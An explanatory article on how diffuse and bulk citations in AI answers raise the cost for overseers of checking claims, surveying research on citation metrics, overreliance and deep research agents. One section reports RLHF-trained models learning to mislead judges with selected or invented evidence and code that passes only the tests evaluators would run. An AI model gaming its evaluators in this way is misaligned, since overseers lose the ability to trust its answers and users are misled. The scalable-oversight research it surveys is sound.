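# How diffuse and bulk citations shift the work of checking AI answers onto overseers

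## Why AI answers carry citations and who checks them

AI systems that search the web before answering usually cite their sources with links or references. A language model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. Citations let the reader check the answer against its sources. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) call this property verifiability, a term they take from Wikipedia, and say that an AI search engine's citations should fully support every statement it makes about the outside world.

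Citations only help if somebody checks them. An overseer is anyone who must judge an AI's output: a rater whose judgments train the model, a reviewer, an evaluator, or an ordinary user. Sometimes the overseer is now another AI system. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, and warn that human operators may struggle to verify that oversight.

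Suppose a user asks whether a city has got better at mending its water mains, and the assistant answers that leaks wasted 18 per cent less water in 2023 than in 2019. The way the assistant cites this figure greatly affects how hard it is to check.

An AI answer might quote a sentence from page 47 of a water utility's annual report. The overseer turns to that page, confirms that the sentence is there, reads the lines around it in case its figure covers only one district, and decides whether it supports the answer. A pinpoint citation like this gives the exact place of the support, such as a page, a paragraph or a quoted passage. A claim is locally checkable if an overseer can judge it by reading one short, identified passage with a little of its context.

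Or the answer might cite the same 200-page annual report without giving a page. This is bulk evidence, meaning a long document or a large set of documents cited without saying where the support lies. The overseer could search for "18" and find nothing useful, because the report might list only the yearly losses in cubic metres, under the heading "non-revenue water", so that readers have to work out the percentage themselves. If a search finds nothing, the support may be missing, or the overseer may have searched for the wrong term. Professional checkers have the same problem. The guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), written for annotators who compare sentences in AI research reports with the notes behind them, recommend searching with Ctrl+F and then trying paraphrases of the key terms, since the writer may have reworded the source. *SemanticCite* (2025) describes how readers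 of scientific papers must stop reading, obtain the cited work, search it for the relevant passage and then find their place again.

The assistant might instead cite twelve web pages for the one sentence. One page could give the 2019 figure and another the 2023 figure. Several could reprint the same press release, and a few could concern a different city. The overseer has to open them, work out which part of the claim each one bears on, and put the pieces together. Evidence is diffuse when an answer cites many sources for one claim without showing which source supports which part. The two forms can also combine, as when the twelve links lead to twelve long reports.

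The claim about the leaks may be perfectly true in every version, and the evidence for it real.

### What counts as support

A source supports a claim when a reader would conclude that the source establishes it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this into a test. Annotators put "According to" and the source in front of the claim, then ask whether an ordinary hearer would agree with the resulting sentence. In their example, the claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the source is a paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The number 25 appears there only as a day of the month, but the claim passes because the hearer can do the subtraction. The table of cubic metres in the utility's report would pass in the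 same way.

The test measures only whether a source supports a claim, not whether the source is right. If the utility has miscounted its leaks, its report still supports the claim. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of sources to other measures. They also let the "source" be a pointer to particular paragraphs or sentences within a larger collection, so the framework allows but does not require pinpoint citation.

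Two scores build on this idea, usually in the form Liu and colleagues gave them. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the claims they are attached to. Liu and colleagues count a citation that only partly supports its claim if the claim's citations together fully support it and none does so alone.

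In the leak example, suppose that two of the twelve web pages hold one figure each and the other ten are useless. The two pages together establish the claim, so recall is 1 out of 1, or 100 per cent. Precision is 2 out of 12, about 17 per cent. This low score correctly indicates that the evidence is diffuse. Liu and colleagues illustrate the general point with the extreme case of an answer that cites every page on the internet for each statement, which would have high recall and low precision.

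The warning does not cover bulk evidence. The single citation to the 200-page report scores 100 per cent on both measures, because the report does contain the figures. The quotation from page 47 scores the same, as do twelve pages that each state the whole claim somewhere in the middle. Neither score accounts for verification cost, the time and effort an overseer needs to decide whether the cited evidence supports a claim, so a system can score perfectly on both while leaving its users a great deal to read.

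A citation to page 47 of a report differs from a citation to the whole report in granularity, the size of the unit a citation points to. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure granularity as the number of consecutive sentences in each citable chunk of a document. They distinguish it from citation volume, the total number of sentences cited for a statement. Three single sentences and one three-sentence paragraph have the same volume but different granularity. Designers of AI systems commonly prefer fine citations because they are easier for people to check, but the smallest unit is not always the best. If a citation points only to the sentence "It fell by 18 per cent", the reader needs the sentence before it to know what fell.

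### From one judge's choice to a model's behaviour

Developers use human judgments to train models as well as to test them, so an overseer's shortcuts can affect more than the answer being judged. In the usual procedure, a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Suppose one answer about the leaks has the quotation from page 47 and the other has the twelve links, and a hurried judge picks the second without opening any of the links. Developers collect many such choices, called preference data, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that judges chose. They then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

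No one in this sequence opens the twelve pages. If judges tend to favour answers with many links without checking them, the reward model can learn to score links highly whether or not they support anything, and the model trained against it will supply links that may not support its claims.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this mechanism in an experiment with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure just outlined. In one part, people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), more than most people can read in that time. The researchers trained the model against a reward model built from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models. After training, people approved the answers 9.4 percentage points more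 often, but the answers were correct about as often as before. People accepted 46.7 per cent of the model's wrong answers before training and 70.2 per cent afterwards. The trained models had learned, among other habits, to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

In the programming part of the study, Wen and colleagues first observed that their judges ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on a program. To simulate such a judge, they then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but still passed the tests evaluators would think of. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness.

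The study used models with seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and did not vary the number of citations. It does establish that ordinary training can widen the gap between how correct answers look and how correct they are, in aspects that judges do not check. Whether the number of citations is one of those aspects needs separate evidence.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker or busier judge can supervise a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions, one from Amodei and colleagues in 2016 about using limited human oversight effectively in training, and one from Bowman and colleagues in 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bulk evidence mostly poses the problem in the 2016 definition, because an overseer needs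 no special ability to read a table on page 143 after finding it.

### Missing sources, missing support and support nobody can find

People who complain about AI citations often mean different faults. The best known is the source that does not exist. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that academic references follow a rigid template, which a language model can fill with author names, venues and technical terms that often occur together in the field, so the result looks like a real reference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a web link as invented if it led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, held no copy from any date. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the links from ten systems, now superseded, were invented by this measure. Software can catch this fault comparatively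 easily. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers, dead links of all kinds fell below 1 per cent.

A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including the leading ones of early 2026, on research questions. The leading models' links worked more than 94 per cent of the time and usually led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 per cent of the cited claims passed a check against the page's content. LLM judges (language models that grade answers in place of people) did the checking, after the researchers had calibrated them by reviewing 50 to 100 judgments by hand. Human authors also cite sources that do not support their claims. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and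 colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Other authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and a 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that it covered only hospital patients.

Diffuse and bulk evidence create a different problem, because the support may well exist but take too much work to find. An overseer who gives up on page 60 of the utility's report leaves the claim unverified without showing that it is wrong, and must either accept it on trust or reject something that may be true. Researchers can easily confuse this problem with missing support when they measure citations. The judges used by Onweller and colleagues gave a score of zero to claims that the source contradicted, claims it did not contain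 and claims they were uncertain about, so a low score does not show how many claims had support that the judges failed to recognise.

The best direct evidence that finding the supporting passage in a source is a burden in its own right comes from peer review, where experts check citations as part of their work. Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The most common difficulty was lack of time (87.7 per cent), followed by locating the exact statement in the cited source (63.1 per cent), unfamiliarity with the field (43.3 per cent) and lack of access to the cited paper (40.4 per cent). Asked an open question about what tools they would like, reviewers most often requested help finding the supporting passage. The percentages are rough, because fewer than one in twenty of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care more about citations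 than most. Still, the results fit the earlier interviews, in which reviewers said they checked the few citations they thought important and accepted the rest unchecked.

Somebody may also have found the passage already. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, lists locating the evidence for each claim among the tasks of checking a scientific paper, and points out that every new reader has to repeat these tasks. A writer who records once that the figure is on page 47 saves a hundred careful readers from each having to look for it.

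### No intent to hide is needed

An AI system that attaches twelve links to an answer can shift the work of checking onto its overseers without planning to, unlike a lawyer who deliberately buries a damaging letter among ten thousand irrelevant ones. Training is one way this can happen, as described above. If judges reward answers that look thorough, the model learns to produce answers that look thorough. Wen and colleagues used ordinary rewards and gave no instruction to mislead, but the people in their study were still misled more often.

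The design of search tools can also make citations diffuse. In one of the two interfaces to OpenAI's web search tool, each citation gives the page's address and title and marks where the model's answer used it with a start and end position. The documentation lists no matching field for the position in the source. The tool lets reasoning models open a page and search within it, so a system may well have found the right passage when it wrote the sentence, but the citation format has no place to record the location. A developer can fix that without retraining any model or settling what the model was trying to do. Anthropic's search tool, according to its documentation, adds up to 150 characters of the cited text to each citation, roughly a sentence, which a user can paste into the search box of a 200-page report.

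## What it costs to check a claim and when people stop checking

To verify a cited claim, an overseer has to open the source, find the relevant passage and understand it in context. If no single passage is enough, they also have to combine several. Opening a source usually takes seconds, though a paywall or a very large file can make it slower. Finding the passage can take anywhere from no time to several hours.

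Understanding a passage takes more than reading it. According to Ma, a checker of scientific papers must also recover assumptions the author never stated and make sure that the evidence supports the claim. In the leak example, the reader of the utility's table has to find out whether "non-revenue water" means only leaks, because utilities often include theft and faulty meters under that heading. If the 2019 and 2023 figures come from different web pages, the reader also has to confirm that both use the same unit and cover the same area before comparing them.

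The form of a citation can greatly change how long a claim takes to check, even when the claim and the quality of the evidence are the same. Suppose an overseer reads 240 words a minute. A quoted passage of 60 words takes 15 seconds to read, or 45 seconds with another 60 words of context on either side. A 60,000-word report takes 250 minutes, a thousand times as long as the quotation alone. Twelve web pages of 5,000 words each take the same 250 minutes, plus the time to open twelve links.

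### Finding support is easier than ruling it out

An overseer can stop as soon as they find the support, so many checks will take less than 250 minutes. If the passage is equally likely to be anywhere in the report, an overseer who starts on the first page reaches it after 125 minutes on average. Diffuse evidence takes longer to find. Suppose two of the twelve web pages hold one figure each, and the overseer reads the pages in full, one at a time, in random order. On average, they find the second figure after between eight and nine pages, or about three hours.

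If the support is missing, the overseer can be sure of that only after reading the whole report without a lapse in attention. Suppose the cited reports support 90 of a hundred claims like the one about the leaks, and the other ten have no support. Halfway through each report, an overseer would have found the support for 45 claims. Ten of the 55 claims still in doubt would be unsupported, so two hours of reading without finding support would raise the chance that it is missing from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent. After nine tenths of the report, the chance would be 53 per cent.

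*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a similar asymmetry in mazes, which it calls one-sided verifiability. If an AI draws a valid path to the exit, a person who follows it knows that a way out exists, but if the path runs through a wall, the person knows only that this path is wrong, since there may be another. A pinpoint citation has the same limitation, because a sentence on another page might support the claim even if the quoted one does not. But the overseer can tell within seconds that the evidence offered is inadequate, which would take four hours with a citation to the whole report, and can then reject it or ask for better.

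### Why keyword search does not remove the cost

People check a figure in a 60,000-word report by searching for it with Ctrl+F, so the 250 minutes needed to read the whole report would be a poor estimate of how long most people spend on a check. When an answer keeps the wording of its source, a search can make a long report almost as quick to check as a quotation.

The overseer still has to read what the search finds. The word "leak" might occur 40 times in a water utility's report, and reading 60 words around each occurrence would take ten minutes. Searching twelve web pages takes twelve searches, or more if the first search term fails.

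A search can also fail when the support is there, as the search for "18" did in the utility's report. Each synonym that fails makes it slightly more likely that the support is missing, but the overseer can never be sure of having tried them all. Keyword search therefore saves the most time on claims that have support. Unsupported claims, which the overseer most needs to catch, still take a lot of work to rule out. Software that searches by meaning handles rewording better, but when it finds nothing, the overseer has to trust that result or read the report.

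### When a check is worth its cost

As a simple rule, a claim is worth checking when p × H > C, where p is the chance of an error, H is the harm the error would do, and C is the effort of checking.

Suppose a council official wants the leak figure for a briefing note. Correcting and apologising for a wrong figure would take an hour, so H is 60 minutes. If the official thinks the answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a check is worth up to 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes. That is easily enough time to read the quoted passage, but not 40 search results. Reading the whole report would not be worthwhile even if the figure were certainly wrong, because it would take more than four hours and dealing with the error would take only one.

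| What the overseer reads | Time needed | Harm that would justify it, at a 10% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| One quoted passage of 60 words | 15 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Forty search results, 60 words each | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| The whole report, or all twelve web pages | 250 minutes | 2,500 minutes (nearly 42 hours) |

The official could still spend the six minutes reading the report, but that would cover only 1,440 words, or 2.4 per cent of it. Someone reading from the first page would find the passage about one time in forty and otherwise learn almost nothing, so it makes more sense not to open the report than to check a little of it.

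The rule assumes that a check always catches an error. If a hurried check would catch only half of them, it is worth three minutes instead of six. The rule also assumes that the person checking bears the harm of a missed error. A rater paid by the hour to compare AI answers loses little by approving a wrong one, because the harm falls on the people who later use the model. The rater's own interests may therefore justify far less checking than the consequences do. Time limits can reduce checking further. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges had three minutes for a passage that takes about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

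Skipping a check is not always a mistake. Fok and Weld argue that a person's reliance on an AI should be judged by whether they had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. They consider it misleading to judge by whether the AI turned out to be right. If a person gets 60 per cent of a certain kind of question right and the AI gets 99.999 per cent, relying on the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. By that standard, the official who accepts the leak figure without checking may be acting reasonably.

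This defence depends on knowing the error rate, which people learn by checking. If every user sensibly decides that the twelve links are not worth opening, nobody will notice when the chance of error rises from 10 per cent to 30.

### The cost account of overreliance

People often accept an AI's answer when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. In many experiments, explanations from the AI have failed to reduce overreliance or have increased it. Some researchers blame cognitive biases, such as trusting an answer more just because it comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed instead that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants.

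Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved in pilot tests. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Some participants also saw the AI's route through the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

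The first study varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the AI's suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the AI's route made no detectable difference in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. Highlighting did reduce overreliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50), which take the most effort to solve alone.

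In the second study, some participants saw the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right," instead of a highlighted line. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line. In an unplanned analysis, the written directions did no better than no explanation.

The third study, also exploratory, made errors as obvious as possible by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In the fourth study, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. The fifth measured how much pay people would give up to have the AI's explanation. They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted line than for the written directions.

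The written directions are the closest thing in these studies to bulk evidence. They described the route completely and accurately, and anyone who traced them through the maze could have caught the AI's error. But they did not measurably help people catch it, apparently because tracing them was too much work.

Checking a maze differs from checking a cited claim. Each maze had one right answer, little depended on getting it right, and a wrong route visibly crossed a wall, whereas a source that supports only half of a claim shows no such visible error. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know how far their results extend to high-stakes decisions or to questions without a clear answer. The studies do establish that overreliance changes with effort and reward, which would be surprising if it were a fixed bias.

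Fok and Weld make a more general argument. They hold that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. An account of how the AI reached its answer, however faithful, may be useless for this. They collected 29 tests of AI explanations from published studies and asked whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone:

- In 24 of the tests, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. A typical one listed the factors that had counted most in a prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend. In 21 of these tests the pair failed to beat the better of the two. In the other three it succeeded, but it also succeeded when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.
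- In the remaining five, which include the maze studies, people could verify the answer from the explanation. The pair did better than either alone in all five.

Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the studies had been published, and there are only five successes, so the table supports a plausible argument but does not prove it. In one of their examples, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it, so the reader can stop checking there. In another, the AI says that a film review is favourable and highlights a few admiring phrases. The reader then has to read the rest of the review, because it may end by calling the film terrible.

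Fok and Weld compare the cases where explanations are useful to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. A path through a maze is also easier to check than to find, and a sentence in a 60,000-word report is quick to check once someone has said where it is. An explanation can help without being complete. Fok and Weld suggest that drawing 90 per cent of the path might save enough effort. But the explanation has to fit the question. To convince someone that one exit is the nearest of three, an AI would have to draw the shortest paths to all three. Similarly, a quotation about one city's leaks cannot establish that the city loses less water than any other.

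### What people do with citations

Citations can affect both sides of the rule p × H > C. A pinpoint citation lowers C by making the claim quicker to check. But any citation may also lower the reader's estimate of p by making the answer look safer. If twelve links persuade a reader that the chance of error is 5 per cent instead of 10, the time worth spending on a check falls from six minutes to three, even though the twelve pages take just as long to read.

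A long list of sources is a weaker sign of care than it used to be, because a model can attach twelve links in seconds, while a person had to spend time collecting them. Ma argues that producing a plausible scientific paper once took so much time and expertise that the effort filtered out some unreliable work, and that AI has weakened this filter without making papers correspondingly easier to verify.

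In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust. In March 2024 they had 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations, shown as bare numbers. Some participants got valid links, which the researchers found by searching Google for pages relevant to the answer. Others got random links taken from other people's questions.

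Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was too small to distinguish from chance. Random links earned less trust than valid ones, but Ding and colleagues report that they still earned more than no citations. The researchers treated some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results are probably less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

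This evidence suggests that people trust an answer with one citation about as much as an answer with five. But every answer a given participant saw had the same number of citations, and a judge who compares a sparsely cited answer with a heavily cited one might react differently. Records of preference votes are better evidence of how judges respond to that comparison.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10 per cent. To count as checking, a participant only had to move the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. Of the 96 people who saw one citation per answer, 24 checked at least once, compared with 59 of the 101 who saw five.

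People checked more when there were more citations, which can still fit the idea that effort discourages checking. Hovering over a citation number takes only a moment whether there are five or one, and a row of five is easier to hover over by accident. The experiment did not measure how many people opened a source or read it. When people checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. This suggests that the extra trust in answers with random links came mainly from people who had not looked at the links.

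Ding and colleagues note that their participants, who came from an online survey platform, may be more comfortable with technology than most people. Participants also received two dollars no matter how carefully they checked, so they had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, also in early 2024, with 4,927 American adults. Participants rated answers that Google's AI search feature had given to nine set questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links to sources, and another of 814 saw them without links. The links raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect that a small study would probably have missed.

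The researchers also tested whether people notice bad links. Each person in the group with links saw seven answers suitable for the test. In three of them, chosen at random, the researchers had replaced one link with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Average trust fell by 0.021 points, which could easily be chance. For broken links, the data rule out a fall of much more than 0.05 points. The estimate for irrelevant pages is less precise, so a fall of about 0.14 points remains possible.

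People can't discover that a link is broken without clicking on it, so the most likely explanation is that few people did. The experiment cannot confirm this because Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating scales. On average, links added about a third of a click and six seconds per page, which is enough time to read 24 words.

The test changed only one link in an answer and left the text unchanged, so it does not show how people would react if every source were bad. The participants answered set questions for a flat fee of $2.40, and people who need an answer for their own decisions may check more carefully. The sample covered only the United States.

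People asked to judge an answer's accuracy do not necessarily open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, but did not mention the references to them. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates of the nine systems, at about 22 and 12 per cent respectively. It gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so a thorough check would have taken a long time. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above four out of five.

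Twelve students are far too few to rank nine systems or to represent users in general. The systems date from July 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Ouyang and Narechania also point out that mouse movements are an incomplete measure of attention, since a person can read the name of a source without moving the mouse over it.

Outside experiments, people click even less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 per cent of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages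 without one.

The 1 per cent figure slightly understates how often people opened cited sources, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. Many of these searches were probably for things that nobody would bother to verify, such as a shop's opening hours.

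A click takes about a second, so the effort of opening a source cannot alone explain such low rates. People may expect the reading afterwards to take too long, or they may already trust the answer or not care much whether it is right. These studies cannot distinguish between these explanations because none compared a link to a whole document with a link to the exact passage. Studies of interfaces that show exact passages come closer to doing so.

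Some people seem to decide whether to check an answer before they have seen it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that got half the answers wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether people checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every time and others never did. The rule p × H > C describes such people poorly if they do not revise their estimate of p from one answer to the next.

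Participants who did check rarely used the chatbot's links, which made up only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Instead, they ran a new search or asked another AI system. Yazan and colleagues had placed a "Web Search" button beneath every chatbot answer, which may have drawn people away from the links. A new search or another AI system may reveal whether an answer is true, but not whether the cited source supports it. Consulting other AI systems was associated with more correct answers, while ordinary web searching was not.

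## How current AI research systems cite

A deep research agent is an AI system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Most of these systems divide the work among several models, or several copies of one model, which pass along summaries of their results. One model may have read the sentence on page 47 of the utility's report, but the user usually gets only a link to the whole document.

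### Where the page number gets lost

The agent first sends queries to a search engine, which returns web addresses with short extracts. It can then open the pages but often doesn't. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 per cent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 per cent. Luna worked almost entirely from extracts with a median length of 585 characters, or about a hundred words. An agent that cites a 200-page report based on such an extract may never have the page number the extract came from.

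*Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes the later steps in three open-source systems. A "searcher" condenses what the search found, a "researcher" turns that material into notes with links, and an "orchestrator" writes the report. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher also copies passages word for word, but the orchestrator receives the researcher's notes, not those passages. In the leak example, the researcher might take the 2019 loss from one page and the 2023 loss from another, then write down a fall of 18 per cent with links to both. That figure appears on neither page. The orchestrator may then keep both links, one or none.

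The study checked about 200 sentences or passages from most components of AI-Q for faithfulness to what the component had received and for correct citation. Only 3.8 per cent of the copied passages were faulty, compared with 70.8 per cent of the sentences in the researcher's notes and 30.9 per cent of the orchestrator's sentences. These rates exclude lost page numbers, though those are lost at the same handovers. The study traced 84.7 per cent of the faulty citations in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. In about 70 per cent of the orchestrator's errors, the sentence was faithful to the notes and only the citations were wrong.

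Giving the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the notes raised citation recall from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. The quality of the reports did not clearly change. The test had only 50 questions, and the gain in recall is little larger than the standard error of either figure, so some of that gain may be chance. Still, a system can apparently pass a source's exact words to the writing step without making the report worse.

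Some systems add citations only at the end. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) describes a design in which several subagents search separately and return their findings to a lead agent. Once the report is finished, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through it and the documents to match sentences to sources that other agents had already used.

The output format can discard the location in the source even if every earlier step has kept it, as in OpenAI's web search tool. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* gives an example with the same fields: a web address, a title and two positions in the answer. The December 2025 preview of Google's agent appears to have returned much the same thing. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Deep Research agent*, lists a redirecting link and two positions for each citation.

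### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) audited public AI search engines and deep research agents as they stood on 27 August 2025. Of its 303 questions, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in various fields.

A language model split each answer into statements and marked those that were filler. Software then tried to download the text of every source the answer listed, but about 15 per cent of the links failed. The researchers built two grids for each answer, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix shows which sources each statement cites. An LLM judge filled in the factual-support matrix, marking every source that supports a statement, whether or not the statement cites it. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with human verdicts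 (0.62 on 100 test cases).

In an invented example of how the grids work, an answer makes three statements about the city's water and lists four sources. The table combines both grids.

| Statement | Annual report | Press release | News article | Trade magazine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks wasted 18% less water in 2023 than in 2019 | cited, supports | cited, supports | – | – |
| The utility replaced 40 km of mains | supports | cited, supports | cited, supports | – |
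| The new mains caused the fall | cited | – | cited | cited |

Three of DeepTRACE's eight measures assess the answer's text: whether it gives only one side of a debate, whether it is both one-sided and highly confident, and what share of its statements are relevant to the question. The other five come from the grids.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 4 |
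| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 3 |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to cover every supported statement | 1 of 4 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 4 of 7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting pairs of statement and source that the answer cites | 4 of 5 |

The answer's third statement, about the cause, has the most citations but no support. The answer still looks well sourced because it uses every source on its list and gives every statement at least two citations. A reader can confirm the first statement by finding one passage in the annual report, but has to check three whole documents to discover that the third is unsupported.

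If the answer also cited ten reprints of the press release for the first statement, its citation accuracy would rise from 57 per cent to 82 per cent (14 of 17), even though the third statement would still be unsupported. The padding would show in source necessity, which would fall from 25 per cent to 7. Citation thoroughness would also fall, from 80 per cent to 56, because the reprints support the second statement too and the answer does not cite them there. The paper computes source necessity with a method for minimum vertex cover, a related but different problem, so its published figures for that measure may not match the definition exactly.

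The results for real systems varied enormously:

| System | Sources listed per answer | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat ARI | 198.6 | 62.9% | 39.3% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |
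| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Bing Chat | 4.0 | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| You.com | 3.5 | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity | 3.4 | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.4 | 47.0% | 39.8% |

Listing many sources did not guarantee that they supported the answer. YouChat Deep Research listed 57 sources per answer but left two thirds of them uncited, and three quarters of its relevant statements were not supported by any listed source. Copilot and Perplexity Deep Research had short lists and also made statements that their sources did not support.

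The individual figures may be unreliable. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 per cent, ten points below the figure in its table. For GPT-5 Deep Research and YouChat ARI, the shares of relevant and of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100 per cent. The definitions give no reason to expect this, so some entries may be wrong. The judge also compared each statement with only one source at a time. If one page gives the 2019 figure and another gives the 2023 figure, neither page alone supports the 18 per cent, so the statement can count as unsupported even though the two pages together establish it.

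### Working links, relevant pages and supported claims

Onweller and colleagues tested each citation in three ways. First, they checked whether the link opened. Second, an LLM judge read up to 5,000 characters of the page and decided whether it was on the same topic as the claim. Third, a judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page. A page about the city's leak repairs would pass the first two tests for almost any claim about the city's leaks, true or false.

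| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The gap between the second and third columns matters most for overseers in a hurry. If they only glance at a linked page, they will nearly always find that it covers the right subject, and may mistake that for support for the claim.

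Some of the gap may come from the test. Like DeepTRACE, it checked each source separately, so a claim that needs two pages to support it could fail on both. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the writer had not meant it to cover.

LLM judges are also unreliable on this question. In a follow-up from the same group, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claim and citation, many of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of passed citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge passed. A perfect judge scores 1. On factual support, the eight scored between 0.65 and 0.75, too close to rank. Judges with similar scores could still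 differ in leniency, so the choice of judge could shift the percentages for relevance and support in the table above.

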